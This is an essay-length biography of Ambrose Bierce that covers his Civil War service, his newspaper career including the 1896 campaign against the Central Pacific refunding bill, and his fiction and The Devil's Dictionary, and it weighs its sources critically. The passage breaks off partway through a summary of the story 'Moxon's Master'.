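# Ambrose Bierce: soldier, journalist and satirist

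## Early life and service in the Union Army, 1842–1867

Ambrose Gwinnett Bierce (June 24, 1842 – c. 1914) was an American journalist, satirist and short-story writer. He fought for the Union through most of the American Civil War, then wrote for newspapers for about forty years. He disappeared at about seventy-one after setting out for Mexico, which was then in revolution. Readers still know him for *The Devil's Dictionary*, a book of cynical mock definitions, and for war stories such as "An Occurrence at Owl Creek Bridge". Part of his reputation comes from how much fighting he had seen. The poet Walt Whitman predicted that the real war would never get into the books, and Benjamin Schwarz (2002), in *Ambrose Bierce's Civil War*, judged Bierce the one exception.

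Bierce was the tenth child of Marcus Aurelius and Laura Bierce, who had little money and were fond of books. The family moved from Meigs County, in southern Ohio, to Indiana when he was a small boy. At fifteen he left home to become a printer's devil, an apprentice who does odd jobs in a print shop, at the abolitionist paper *The Northern Indianan*. He then lived with his uncle Lucius, a fierce abolitionist who is supposed to have supplied swords to the antislavery militant John Brown. In 1859 Bierce entered the Kentucky Military Institute and stayed about a year. When the Civil War began, he was a waiter and handyman in a store in Elkhart, Indiana.

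Bierce enlisted in the 9th Indiana Infantry on April 19, 1861, within a week of the fall of Fort Sumter. Decades later he wrote that he had been "sufficiently zealous for Freedom to engage in a four years' battle" (quoted in HistoryNet). His first term was for three months, in the mountains of western Virginia. By his account, the regiment's main achievement at Philippi, an early skirmish, was to shoot off a Confederate's leg. In July he carried a dying comrade away from the enemy's breastworks under fire, and the Indianapolis newspapers wrote about him. He re-enlisted in September for three years as a sergeant, according to Skaptason's battlefield guide *What I Saw of Shiloh* (2007), which takes its title from Bierce's memoir.

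### Hazen and Shiloh

Early in 1862 the 9th Indiana came under Colonel William B. Hazen, a West Point graduate who thought its drill slack. He made its officers recite from their tactical manuals late into the evening. Many of the men resented it, but Bierce came to admire him. In *The Crime at Pickett's Mill*, Bierce called Hazen "my master in the art of war" and "the best hated man that I ever knew". Hazen quarreled with Grant, Sherman and Sheridan, and after the war he repeatedly appeared before courts-martial and congressional inquiries.

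In April Hazen's brigade was marching with General Don Carlos Buell's army to join Ulysses S. Grant, who had camped at Pittsburg Landing, Tennessee, with the river behind him. The Confederates attacked Grant's camps on the morning of April 6. The two-day battle, named after the nearby Shiloh chapel, caused about 13,000 Union and 10,700 Confederate casualties.

Bierce wrote about his part in the Battle of Shiloh in "What I Saw of Shiloh", which he later put in the first volume of his Collected Works (1909–1912), a twelve-volume edition he edited himself. He mostly describes what he could see as a sergeant. At dusk he watches the fighting from the far bank. He then crosses by steamer and finds several thousand beaten men huddled under the bluff, where guards use bayonets to keep them off the boats. All night the regiment shuffles forward in the rain, treading on the dead and wounded. In the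 morning he takes a platoon across an open field to support the skirmishers. He expects only a thin enemy line, but a full line of battle opens fire from the woods and a dozen of his men fall. Later he walks into a ravine where burning leaves have killed the wounded of an Illinois regiment. He describes the bodies in detail, then calls them "gallant gentlemen who had got what they enlisted for".

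Bierce blamed Grant. In the memoir he does so ironically, asking why Grant had settled on the enemy's side of the river before Buell arrived and suggesting that perhaps Grant was tired of waiting. In an 1898 newspaper column he wrote bluntly that the surprise had so shaken Grant that he mishandled his army, and that Grant afterwards denied Buell the credit for saving it. *Ambrose Bierce on the Construction of Military History*, an essay in the journal *War, Literature, and the Arts*, compares this with Grant's account, in which his troops were hard pressed but had rallied before Buell's men arrived.

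Skaptason's reconstruction of the battle gives Grant some support. Only four Confederate brigades struggled across the last ravine that evening. Two of them attacked, one without ammunition, and massed artillery stopped them. By dawn three of Grant's divisions had formed a usable line. Bierce, a sergeant on the opposite bank in failing light, was badly placed to judge the fighting. He thought the Confederates needed only one more hour of daylight to complete their victory, and he credited two gunboats with beating back an army, though Skaptason finds that they did no real damage.

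Bierce gives no casualty total for his regiment. Bosserman writes in *Truth in Fiction* that the 9th Indiana lost more men on the second day than any other Union regiment. This claim relies on Paul Fatout's 1954 article about Bierce as a topographer.

Bierce is a more reliable witness to his own brigade's fight, but he gets the timing wrong. He puts the great Confederate assault at three in the afternoon, when it came at about eleven in the morning. He also says he visited the burned ravine during a lull, but he could not have, because Confederates held that ground or other units were fighting over it until his own part in the battle ended. Skaptason thinks Bierce more likely rearranged the events to make a better story than forgot their order. Men of the 9th Illinois reported that their wounded had burned, probably in that ravine, so Bierce did not invent the scene itself. Emerging Civil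 War's *Favorite Passages from Bierce's "What I Saw of Shiloh"* (2026), by a writer of books on the battle, calls the memoir peerless for understanding what Hazen's brigade did on April 7 and praises its sense of terrain.

### Lieutenant and mapmaker

After Shiloh, Bierce became the regiment's sergeant major and then an officer, though writers disagree about when. The best-supported date for his commission as second lieutenant is April 1863, given by Skaptason, who cites the report of Indiana's adjutant general. That report is the state's official roster and the closest of these sources to a service record. The April date may mark the formal commission for a promotion Bierce had received in the field some months before. American Heritage dates his second lieutenancy to December 1, 1862, and his first lieutenancy to within three months of that, and HistoryNet gives similar dates, November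 and February. Fandom's *Ambrose Bierce* dates his commission as first lieutenant to February 1862, which cannot be right because he was still a sergeant at Shiloh two months later. It is apparently a mistake for February 1863.

In 1863 Hazen, now a brigadier general, took Bierce onto his staff as topographical engineer, an officer who scouts ground and draws the maps that commanders use to move and place troops. Bierce rode ahead of the brigade, often between the two armies, and sketched roads, fords, bridges, ravines and the enemy's positions. Some of his maps later went into the atlas of the war's official records. HistoryNet quotes a passage from his short story "George Thurston", whose narrator holds Bierce's old job, in which squadrons of cavalry charge an infantry outpost to give the mapmaker a few minutes to measure the depth of a ford. A staff officer also carried orders and looked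 for lost units. Bierce once found a Kentucky colonel who said he was "sort o' flankin' 'em" but was half a mile off course in thick forest, marching away from his own army.

The work taught him to judge distance and to notice what a fold of ground would hide or where a battery could fire from. He kept the habit, writing in 1887, "I cannot look over a landscape without noting the advantages of ground." The line is quoted in HistoryNet's *The Devil's Topographer*, a review of David M. Owens's 2006 book on the subject. Owens traced the settings of the war stories to real places, and the publisher's summary, University of Tennessee Press' *The Devil's Topographer*, describes their geography as "never wholly fictional but seldom entirely factual". Bierce also pays close attention to terrain in his memoirs. Midway through the Shiloh piece, he stops the action to describe the field, the woods on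 either side of it and the rise beyond, because the reader will need to know the layout.

Much of the Union army broke and retreated on the second day of the Battle of Chickamauga, fought in northern Georgia on September 19 and 20, 1863. Hazen sent Bierce to find artillery ammunition, but Bierce got lost in the confusion and joined General George Thomas, who was covering the retreat with fragments of several divisions. Thomas's men were almost out of cartridges too. Bierce remembered waiting until sunset for an attack that they could have met only with bayonets, but the attack never came.

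### Pickett's Mill

In May 1864, as William T. Sherman began his advance on Atlanta, General Oliver O. Howard and other senior officers backed Bierce's application to West Point. Bierce showed no apparent gratitude in his later treatment of Howard.

"The Crime at Pickett's Mill", first printed in the *San Francisco Examiner* on May 27, 1888, the battle's twenty-fourth anniversary, condemns the way Union commanders handled the attack. Sherman wanted to get around the Confederate right and gave the task to Howard, whose troops marched at less than a mile an hour and then halted for three hours. Hazen thought the plan was for his brigade to lead and others to follow close behind. Bierce, as topographical engineer, had gone forward through the woods, near enough to hear the murmur of the waiting enemy, and the staff had reported it. He then heard General Thomas Wood, the division commander, tell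 Howard, "We will put in Hazen and see what success he has." Howard agreed. Hazen's fifteen hundred men went uphill alone, through ravines and undergrowth that broke up their formation within a minute, against an entrenched force that Bierce puts at two divisions.

Bierce described what he saw there almost as a surveyor would. Each attacking group got no nearer than a certain distance from the Confederate line, and the bodies marked the limit. He reckoned that a third of the dead closest to the works lay within fifteen paces of them and none within ten. He could not explain this "dead-line", since musket fire is no deadlier at ten paces than at fifteen. But he thought it explained why brave men retreat while their courage is still high, which had puzzled him as a young soldier. He believed they perceive, perhaps without knowing it, that nobody gets past the line.

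Bierce estimated that Wood's next brigade arrived forty-five minutes later. Its attack also failed. He put the total loss at about 1,400 men, nearly half of them from Hazen's brigade in under thirty minutes. HistoryNet attributes all 1,400 losses to that half hour, which would have been almost all of Hazen's men. In an 1894 column, Bierce wrote that the brigade lost 600 men in twenty minutes. He blamed Wood and Howard for the attack. He also faulted Sherman for leaving the battle out of his memoirs and Howard for giving it only one sentence in his history.

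Bierce's account of this fight is harder to assess than his account of Shiloh. He quotes the other side at length, and the Confederate general Joseph E. Johnston confirms that he had moved a division across to meet the threat and that the attackers advanced with great determination. Hazen's own book confirms that the brigades that followed got no closer than a hundred yards, but Hazen was Bierce's hero and had his own grievance about the attack. The essay in *War, Literature, and the Arts*, which studies how Bierce thought generals' lies become history, largely accepts his account of the fight but concedes that the reasons for the order are obscure. The evidence that the attack was piecemeal is therefore fairly good, but the charge of criminal negligence is Bierce's inference, made years later with the enemy's reports in front of him.

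### The head wound

On June 23, 1864, the day before his twenty-second birthday, Bierce was following a skirmish line at Kennesaw Mountain, northwest of Atlanta, when a Confederate sharpshooter shot him in the head. According to Emerging Civil War's *"Bitter" Bierce*, the bullet broke the skull near the temple and lodged behind the left ear. Bierce later wrote that his head had been "broken like a walnut". His brother Albert, an artillery officer, found him and carried him to a field hospital, and he then traveled by train to Chattanooga.

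He spent the summer on leave in Indiana, where his engagement to Bernice Wright, whom he had known since his teens, ended. In September he returned to duty and joined the staff of General Samuel Beatty. He saw the battles of Franklin and Nashville, and at Nashville he watched Black infantry charge into a barrier of felled trees and hold there under fire. "Better fighting was never done," he wrote. He resigned in January 1865 because of the wound. UC Libraries' *Ambrose Bierce* places his discharge at Huntsville, Alabama, that month. HistoryNet reports that he marched through the Carolinas with Sherman until April, but his corps had stayed behind in Tennessee.

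Short biographies often say that the wound made Bierce bitter. UC Libraries attributes his cynicism to both the injury and resentment at the war's destruction. The symptoms recorded at the time were physical. HistoryNet mentions fainting fits, and American Heritage describes severe headaches. Later accounts add irritability and attribute it to traumatic brain injury, a modern label, but they name no doctor who examined Bierce and found his character changed. In Library of America's *The Arts Fuse interviews S. T. Joshi about the grim genius* (2012), the critic Bill Marx asked Joshi, Bierce's editor, whether the fiction was a case of "literary PTSD". Psychiatrists adopted PTSD as a diagnosis only in 1980. Joshi answered that the war as a whole had influenced the rest of Bierce's life.

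Much of Bierce's temper predated his head injury at Kennesaw, though nobody can now rule out that the injury altered it. As a boy he rebelled against his parents' religion, was often whipped for misbehavior, and drew satirical cartoons of a schoolteacher he hated. Weeks before Kennesaw he was writing home that he was "weary of the profession of arms" and that his turn to be hit would come. Adolphe de Castro, an early and unreliable biographer, claimed that Bierce had sent his hometown newspaper letters from the field attacking incompetent generals. His lost engagement, lifelong asthma, and the later deaths of both his sons may also have affected his temper. His columns are poor evidence of an injury because he made his living by being savage in print. The war had not put him off soldiering. He closes his Shiloh memoir by marveling that he recalls the horrors with difficulty and "without effort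 all that was gracious and picturesque".

### West with Hazen

For a few months after the war, Bierce worked for the Treasury Department in Selma, Alabama, overseeing cotton shipments, but he left because of corruption in the trade. In the summer of 1866, Hazen invited him on an expedition to inspect army posts across the West. Bierce went as engineer and mapmaker, hoping for a captain's commission in the regular army. The party left Omaha, Nebraska, on horseback and by wagon and reached San Francisco toward the end of the year.

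There he learned that the army was offering him only a second lieutenant's commission, which he refused. He left the army with the brevet rank of major, an honorary promotion for service that usually brought no extra pay or authority. He found work as a night watchman at the San Francisco Mint and began writing to add to his wages. His first pieces appeared in 1867.

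## Newspaper work in San Francisco, London and Washington, 1867–1909

By the end of 1868 Bierce was editing the *San Francisco News Letter*, a weekly, and writing its "Town Crier" column. In it he mocked local people and wrote about local crimes, and the Library of America later reprinted some of the crime pieces. "I was a slovenly writer in those days," he wrote in a letter some forty years later, though he added that he was better than his neighbors. Bertha Clark Pope quotes the letter in her introduction to *The Letters of Ambrose Bierce* (1922).

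San Francisco was so far from other cities that its papers carried little outside news. It was also small enough that most people heard the local news before it could be printed. Editors sold opinions and quarrels instead. In 1847 the *California Star* had called its Monterey rival "a dim, dirty little paper" run by a sycophant and a lickspittle. Through the 1870s and 1880s, by Pope's account, people still bought newspapers largely to see who was being abused that day. Bierce was very good at abuse, and his work for the *News Letter* earned him a reputation along the Pacific Coast.

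### London and "Dod Grile"

In December 1871 Bierce married Mollie Day, a San Francisco socialite, and her father gave the couple a trip to England as a wedding present. In London Bierce wrote for *Fun*, a humor magazine run by Tom Hood the younger, under the pen name "Dod Grile". He also continued "Town Crier" in another magazine, *Figaro*. The editors of *Fun* sometimes gave him strange old woodcuts, and he wrote satirical tales and fables to fit them, which he collected in *Cobwebs from an Empty Skull* (1874). Two earlier Dod Grile books, *The Fiend's Delight* and *Nuggets and Dust*, consisted largely of old *News Letter* pieces, and sources date them to 1872 or 1873. The statesman William Gladstone found *Cobwebs* in a second-hand bookshop and praised it, which improved Bierce's reputation among literary Londoners. Few other people knew the books, however, and he was sometimes short of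 money.

Bierce's oddest job in London was writing a paper for the exiled Empress Eugénie in 1874. Henri Rochefort, a radical French journalist, had constantly attacked her and Napoleon III in his Paris paper *La Lanterne*. When Rochefort, also in exile, announced that he would revive the paper in London, the Empress secretly copyrighted the title *The Lantern* and started a paper of that name to undermine him. Bierce got the job through James Mortimer, the editor of *Figaro*, and wrote all twelve pages himself. He was delighted that an empress had hired him for "the pursuit of another journalist".

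*The Lantern* ran for two issues, which Pope writes were enough to make Rochefort flee to Belgium. She seems to be following Bierce's comic version, and it is hard to believe that so small a paper drove out a man who had spent years fighting an empire.

Pope also says Bierce stayed in London until 1876, which is probably a year too late. According to UC Libraries, he sent his wife and two sons home in the spring of 1875 and followed in the fall, shortly before his daughter Helen was born that year.

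### "Prattle"

In 1877 Bierce became associate editor of *The Argonaut*, another San Francisco weekly, and began writing "Prattle", his signed column of satire and comment. He resumed the column at *The Wasp* in 1881, which some accounts mistakenly give as the year it began. Pope reports that he had used the title for a similar column in *The Lantern*, before either paper was founded.

Around 1879 Bierce interrupted his newspaper work to go to the Dakota Territory as general agent of the Black Hills Placer Mining Company, which hoped to wash gold from gravel near Deadwood. The company went broke. According to UC Libraries, he was back in San Francisco in the spring of 1881, when he became an editor at *The Wasp*, a satirical weekly. There he revived "Prattle" and began printing mock definitions under the heading "The Devil's Dictionary".

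One common chronology lists Bierce as editor of *The Wasp* from January 1, 1881, to September 11, 1885, while UC Libraries dates his last contribution to 1886. Both could be right if he kept writing for the paper after he stopped editing it. But the chronology also has him editing the paper some months before the date UC Libraries gives for his return to San Francisco, so 1886 is the safer date for the end of his connection with the paper.

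In March 1887 Bierce joined the *San Francisco Examiner*. The young William Randolph Hearst, whose millionaire father had just given him the paper, hired Bierce to help it attract attention. (Pope gives 1886, but Hearst did not yet have the paper then.) "Prattle" now ran on the Sunday editorial page. S. T. Joshi, who has edited Bierce's work, told Marx in *Book Interview* that Hearst paid Bierce $25 a week at first and eventually $100, whether or not he wrote anything that week. Bierce felt that this entitled Hearst to first refusal on all his work. He turned down requests from the big magazines, so most of his war stories first appeared in a newspaper.

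The New York Review of Books cites an estimate that Bierce wrote five million words of journalism over his lifetime. As an employee, and sometimes the editor, he had space to fill, and a single issue might contain half a dozen of his pieces, some unsigned and some under invented names. Most of his journalism was what newspapers now call opinion writing.

Bierce reviewed books, and a sentence from him could make or ruin a local writer's reputation, but his usual targets were politicians, rich businessmen and clergymen. Dennis Drabelle, in Pacific Standard's *The Corrections*, nevertheless calls him a conservative who admired businessmen but hated dishonesty more than he revered capitalism. He had little faith in progress and even less in the judgment of crowds. It is harder to say what he defended. Bierce's answer was that condemning a vice implies approval of the opposite virtue. Joshi partly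 accepts this, but observes that Bierce wrote so much about vices and so little about virtues that readers could easily conclude he enjoyed lampooning people for its own sake.

Contemporaries called Bierce "the wickedest man in San Francisco", and later critics have found his satire petty and merciless. Pope, who admired him, placed early American journalism at the lowest stage of comedy, where the pleasure comes from hurting someone, and thought San Francisco had encouraged this kind of humor in him.

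Bierce's defenders have made two arguments. The scholar Lawrence Berkove says that Bierce was disappointed in mankind but did not hate it. Joshi mostly agrees, though he sees a "malicious glee" in the attacks and thinks Bierce grew truly embittered in old age, when he dropped old friends over small slights. The other argument is that such writing is useful. In 1996 a writer in Metroactive praised Bierce for a "public-minded mean-spiritedness" that polite newspapers had lost. That praise fits his attacks on powerful people better than his attacks on bad poets.

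Drabelle concedes in another *Book Interview* with Marx that Bierce sometimes seems to be savaging people simply because he can. He makes an exception for the first half of 1896, when he thinks Bierce had a worthy opponent and produced "analysis laced with invective" instead of the reverse.

### The refunding bill

In the 1860s Congress subsidized the first transcontinental railroad with land and government bonds. The companies sold the bonds to raise cash and would later have to repay the government. The Central Pacific built east from California and met the Union Pacific in Utah in 1869. Its four owners, Collis Huntington, Leland Stanford, Mark Hopkins and Charles Crocker, gave the building contracts to a firm they secretly owned. By Drabelle's figures, each of them drew off about $20 million. Hopkins destroyed the firm's ledgers. By 1896 Huntington, aged 74, was the only owner still alive,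 and the debt was coming due.

A schedule in *Central Pacific Railroad Company* lists the company's debt as $77,043,630.66, including the debt of the Western Pacific, a smaller line. Of this, $27.9 million was principal and $49.2 million was interest, equivalent to simple interest of six percent a year over roughly three decades. Marion Cannon, a California congressman, also gave a figure of about $77 million to the House committee on the Pacific railroads in 1894, and said that the Union and Central Pacific together owed about $178 million.

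The refunding bill would have delayed the railroads' repayment of their government debt. According to Drabelle, Huntington asked Congress to put off repayment for another 75 years. Joshi, who with David E. Schultz has been publishing a collected edition of Bierce's journalism since 2022, likewise describes the bill as a nearly unlimited extension. Older accounts exaggerate its effect. Pope wrote that it would have released the Central Pacific from its obligations, and others have said that it would have excused the railroads from repaying at all. The practical difference may have been small, since Huntington and everyone who had lent the money would have died long before the government was repaid.

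It is doubtful that the railroads hoped to slip the bill through Congress without hearings, as the popular story also claims. Cannon was arguing against an extension in 1894, and a Senate committee held hearings that the Senate ordered printed in June 1896 as *Government Debt of the Pacific Railroads*. Huntington's advantage was that the subject was old, distant and dull. He also had about two dozen lobbyists and the support of the Republican Party, which controlled both houses.

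Hearst, a Democrat, sent Bierce to Washington in mid-January with a team of reporters, cartoonists and accountants, and announced the trip on the *Examiner*'s front page. He was ready to pay for a special Washington edition so that congressmen could read the attacks. Bierce worked from a hotel near the White House and wrote more than sixty articles.

Bierce's first opening came in early February, when the *Washington Post*, which was friendly to Huntington, printed a telegram endorsing the extension, supposedly signed by prominent Californians. Some of them had never heard of the telegram and opposed the bill. Bierce wrote several articles about it.

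Then Huntington testified before a House committee, and Bierce described the performance in the form of a tribute, replacing each expected virtue with a vice. He begins by granting that Huntington is "not altogether bad". Instead of tempering justice with mercy, Huntington "tempers invective with falsehood". He says ugly things about his enemies but has "the tenderness to be careful that they are mostly lies". Bierce supposes that one of those enemies, San Francisco mayor Adolph Sutro, may outlive Huntington, but that Huntington's rancor will outlive everything, because "It is his immortal part." Readers could enjoy this without knowing anything about railroad bonds, and Drabelle reports that people in Washington were soon waiting for each day's installment. However, the passage does not answer Huntington's testimony, and Bierce needed other material to do so.

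A hostile senator asked Huntington how much of his own money he had put into the railroad at the start, and Huntington said he had put in a great deal. The senator then handed him his Sacramento tax records from the early 1860s, which suggested modest means. Assessors in 1861 valued the partners' property in Sacramento County at $118,035. Bierce told his readers that Huntington had been "caught in rank perjury". The records did not prove that, because an assessment for one county does not show what a man could raise or borrow elsewhere, but they did weaken Huntington's claim that he had earned his millions by risking a fortune.

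Bierce was harsher on Grove Johnson, the only member of California's delegation who backed the railroad. He called Johnson a hireling and wrote that at one hearing Johnson bowed a "goatlike head" and smelled faintly of violets.

The Republican majority stood by Huntington until he asked for another favor. Southern California wanted a deepwater port, and Huntington pressed Congress to choose Santa Monica, where he owned land. His self-interest was obvious to anybody. Bierce's next article was headlined "Another Thieves' Scheme on the Pacific Coast." California's Republican leaders, worried about the fall elections, decided to oppose the railroad bill, and the national party went along with them.

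#### The reply to Huntington

In the best-known story about the campaign, Huntington stopped Bierce on the steps of the Capitol and told him to name his price. Bierce supposedly answered, "My price is one hundred thirty million dollars," and added that if he was out of town, Huntington could pay his friend, the Treasurer of the United States.

There are good reasons to doubt this version. Drabelle quotes freely from Bierce's Washington articles but omits the exchange. The sum is also wrong, some $53 million more than the Central Pacific owed and $48 million less than Cannon's total for both companies. Bierce had been writing about these debts for weeks and would have known the figure. He may have said something similar, but the wording, and certainly the number, should be treated as legend unless a report from 1896 supports them.

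#### The vote

In Drabelle's account, the fight ended about five months after it began, when the Republicans changed their minds. The House did not vote until January 1897, when Bierce had been back in California since November. The bill, H.R. 8189, would have amended the railroad acts of 1862, 1864 and 1878, according to the heading of a speech that James McLachlan of California gave on January 9.

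*The House Refuses*, a report in the *Ann Arbor Register*, gives the vote counts. Members first considered two substitutes for the bill. John Bell's would have extended the debt at three percent interest if the railroads first paid off the mortgages that ranked ahead of the government's claim. It lost by 110 votes to 150. Another, from a Mr. Harrison of Alabama, would have appointed three cabinet officers to negotiate a settlement, and lost 55 to 214. The House then defeated the bill itself, 168 to 102.

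The size of the defeat surprised the bill's supporters. They had predicted victory up to the last moment, according to another newspaper report, *Funding Bill Defeated*. If so, the bill's fate was still undecided when Bierce left Washington, and the story that his journalism defeated it in five months is too simple.

Historians still give him much of the credit for the bill's defeat. Joshi thinks it failed largely because of Bierce. Drabelle's account is more specific and easier to check. He argues that Bierce made the bill notorious, which frightened California's Republicans before an election, and that they swayed the national party. Yet Californians had disliked the railroad for years. In 1883, during a lawsuit against the surviving partners, the widow of their former associate David Colton released letters in which Huntington recommended bribing state legislatures, and by 1896 nearly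 all of the state's congressmen opposed him. Bierce probably did more than any other writer to make people outside California care, but it is not known how many of the 168 votes he changed.

The government reached a settlement in 1899 after long negotiations, according to the Online Archive of California, which says that it eventually led to repayment. A dispatch printed as *The Central Pacific Debt* reports that a government commission and the railroad's bankers agreed on payments every six months for ten years, secured by Central Pacific bonds. These terms were much closer to Harrison's rejected proposal than to what Huntington had wanted.

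### Washington and the break with Hearst

Bierce later returned to Washington for good, in 1897 according to Pope and in 1899 according to other accounts. He wrote for Hearst's *New York American* and for some years ran a department in the magazine *Cosmopolitan*.

Writers disagree about where Bierce stood when the United States fought Spain and took the Philippines. He called the conflict "the Yanko Spanko War", which Drabelle cites as an example of his talent for dismissing things. The label is good evidence that he refused to treat the war with reverence, even though he worked for Hearst, whose papers had campaigned for it. But it does not show whether he thought the war unjust or merely foolish, or what he wanted done with the Philippines. As an old soldier, he believed that civilians could not understand what soldiers went through, so he would have had reason to mock enthusiasm for the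 war even if he accepted the case for fighting it.

His most damaging lines for Hearst came soon after. In 1900 an assassin shot William Goebel, who had claimed the governorship of Kentucky after a disputed election. Bierce wrote a quatrain about the bullet. Nobody could find it in the West, he wrote, and there was a good reason:

> it is speeding here
> To stretch McKinley on his bier.

Bierce said he had meant the poem to express alarm. On that reading, it warned that a country that let one politician's murderer escape was inviting the murder of its president. The poem jokes that the missing bullet is on its way to the president, and few people seem to have objected at the time. In September 1901, an anarchist shot President William McKinley, who died eight days later. The quatrain now looked like a threat, and because Hearst's papers had attacked McKinley so fiercely, rival newspapers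 used it to accuse Hearst of having called for the killing. Elihu Root, McKinley's secretary of war, made the same accusation. Hearst's enemies were able to use the poem against him because it made light of the president's death, although it did not urge anyone to shoot him.

Hearst went on employing Bierce. As he had since 1887, he paid him well, let him write more or less what he liked and put up with the trouble it caused. Still, Bierce complained late in his time with Hearst of being "a chained bulldog". He stopped writing for the *Examiner* in 1906, according to Joshi. UC Libraries puts his final, bitter break with Hearst in 1908, though some accounts say 1909. By then he was in his late sixties and had begun to gather forty years of newspaper work into his Collected Works.

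## Short stories, The Devil's Dictionary and "Moxon's Master", 1881–1912

Bierce also wrote much of his fiction for newspapers. He had published sketches and fables since his London years, but he published most of his war stories between 1888 and 1891, while he was also writing "Prattle" for the *Examiner*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bierce, Ambrose* gives *Examiner* dates for several stories from these years. "For the Ahkoond", in which an explorer visits the ruins of North America in the year 4591, ran in March 1888. "Charles Ashmore's Trail", about a man who vanishes, followed in October, and "The Suitable Surroundings", about a story that kills its readers, in July 1889. "An Occurrence at Owl Creek Bridge" appeared on July 13, 1890.

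### War and horror stories

Bierce put many of these stories into *Tales of Soldiers and Civilians*. In a preface dated September 4, 1891, he complained that the country's chief publishing houses had refused the book, and he credited E. L. G. Steele, a San Francisco merchant, with making it possible. The title page says 1891, though copies probably did not go on sale until early 1892. A London publisher brought it out in 1892 as *In the Midst of Life*.

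"An Occurrence at Owl Creek Bridge" opens on a railroad bridge in northern Alabama, where Union soldiers are about to hang a civilian. Bierce describes the arrangements in exact detail. The prisoner and a sergeant stand at opposite ends of a plank, which will tip when the sergeant steps off. The reader learns where each sentinel stands and how he holds his rifle before learning the prisoner's name or what he has done.

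Then time slows down. The prisoner watches a piece of driftwood, and the racing stream seems sluggish to him. He hears what sounds like a blacksmith's hammer, with longer and longer gaps between the strokes, but it is his own watch. He imagines throwing off the noose, diving away from the bullets and getting home to his wife. Just before the sergeant steps aside, Bierce remarks that these thoughts, "which have here to be set down in words", flashed into the man's brain, so readers have fair warning that a long passage may cover almost no time.

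Bierce leaves the man falling and goes back to explain how he got there. Peyton Farquhar is a planter and slave owner who wants to serve the South but has not joined its army. A soldier in gray tells him that the Yankees have repaired the bridge and will hang any civilian who interferes with it. The reader learns only at the end of the conversation that the soldier is a Union scout. In the last part the rope breaks, and Farquhar swims, dodges gunfire, walks home through a forest and reaches out to his wife. Then he feels a blow on the back of the neck. His body is swinging under the bridge, and he has imagined the whole escape during the drop. Readers can find the clues on a second reading. The stars form strange constellations, he cannot feel the road under his feet, and he escapes just as he had planned to on the plank.

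The usual complaint about Bierce is that stories like this depend on a trick in the last lines. The scholar M. E. Grenander, quoted in Franz Rottensteiner's "Who Was Really Moxon's Master?" (*Science Fiction Studies*, 1988), replied that Bierce's characters are terrified because they have misunderstood their situation, and that the horror comes from seeing how badly their feelings fit the facts. Her argument fits Farquhar well, because the reader shares his mistake and the ending shows how much he wanted to live.

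The surprise ending of "A Horseman in the Sky" is harder to defend. Carter Druse, a young Virginian in the Union army, is guarding a hidden camp when he sees a Confederate horseman on a cliff, looking down at it. He aims at the rider's chest, the rider turns his head, and Druse nearly faints. Then he remembers his father telling him to do whatever he thought was his duty. He aims at the horse and fires, and horse and rider go over the cliff. When a sergeant asks who was on the horse, Druse says, "My father." Bierce has prepared this ending, since the near-faint and the change of target make sense in retrospect. But Druse has known who the rider is since he turned his head, and Bierce reports Druse's thoughts at length while leaving that out.

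Bierce's second collection, *Can Such Things Be?* (1893), leaned toward the supernatural. He liked to give his horrors a physical explanation, or something that resembled one. In "The Damned Thing", first printed in December 1893, an animal is invisible because its color lies outside the range of human sight. He influenced later horror writers partly through names they borrowed. Robert W. Chambers took the lost city of Carcosa from Bierce's "An Inhabitant of Carcosa" (1886), and H. P. Lovecraft took it from Chambers.

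### The Devil's Dictionary

Bierce worked on *The Devil's Dictionary* for far longer than on any of his stories. He says in his preface that he began it in a weekly paper (*The Wasp*) in 1881 and continued it "in a desultory way at long intervals until 1906", but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces his first mock definition back to 1867. In 1906 Doubleday, Page published the entries from A to L as *The Cynic's Word Book*, a title Bierce disliked. According to his later publishers, the last newspaper to print the definitions had forced it on him because of religious scruples. He restored his own title when he completed the alphabet for Volume VII of the Collected Works (1911).

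A typical entry begins like an ordinary definition and becomes satirical in its last few words. Bierce defines the brain as "an apparatus with which we think that we think". "Apparatus" makes the brain a piece of equipment, and the repeated verb makes us doubt that it works. An inventor is someone who makes an ingenious arrangement of wheels, levers and springs "and believes it civilization". Bierce grants that the device is ingenious but mocks the inventor's belief that a clever mechanism improves the people who use it. An admiral is the part of a warship that "does the talking while the figure-head does the thinking", which credits a piece of carved wood with more intelligence than the officer.

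The longest joke about thought in the opening pages is the verse under "Abracadabra". Philosophers gather around a bald, bearded sage who never says any other word. They take copious notes and publish enormous commentaries, which Bierce calls "a trickle of text / In a meadow of commentary".

The dictionary frequently mocks religion. It defines an apostate as a leech that finds its turtle has long been dead and attaches itself to a fresh one. Under "Arrest", which Bierce defines as detaining someone accused of unusualness, he quotes an invented scripture: "God made the world in six days and was arrested on the seventh." An accident is "an inevitable occurrence due to the action of immutable natural laws", which leaves no room for providence. Together, these jokes make it hard to think of Bierce as a believer, though they cannot establish whether he was an atheist or an agnostic.

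Other entries have aged badly. Several treat women as vain or mindless. The definition of "African" uses a racial slur, though the joke is probably on white politicians, who use a polite word for Black men who vote their way. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction fairly calls the definitions "sometimes brilliantly and sometimes laboriously cynical". The short ones are usually better than those that end in comic verse by imaginary poets.

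### The Collected Works

The Neale Publishing Company, of New York and Washington, issued a prospectus for the Collected Works in 1908. Bierce revised his earlier writing as he collected it. "The Ashes of the Beacon", a future historian's account of how the American republic fell, began as an 1888 *Examiner* piece that he radically rewrote in 1905. Most of Volume XI (1912) came from *The Shadow on the Dial*, a book of his essays that S. O. Howes had compiled for another publisher, and Bierce revised and added to those too. He also left some of his newspaper definitions out of the dictionary. Later editors searched for them and published fuller versions in 1967 and 2002.

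The Collected Works has caused some confusion about dates because its volumes reuse the titles of earlier books with different contents. The *Examiner* printed "Moxon's Master", for example, on April 16, 1899, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives its original title as "A Night at Moxon's". Bierce added the story to *Can Such Things Be?* only when he enlarged that book as Volume III of the Collected Works in 1909. Critics who date the story to 1909 are using the year of that volume, and those who date it to 1893 are using the year of the book's first edition, which did not contain it.

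### "Moxon's Master"

"Moxon's Master" begins on a stormy night, with the narrator and his friend Moxon, an inventor, sitting by the fire. The narrator asks, "do you really believe that a machine thinks?" A thumping from the workshop, which Moxon lets almost nobody enter, interrupts their talk. Moxon goes in, and the narrator hears a scuffle and a hoarse "Damn you!" Moxon comes back with four bleeding scratches on his cheek and says a machine lost its temper. The narrator suspects someone is hiding there, jokes that the machine should wear "her gloves" next time, and leaves.

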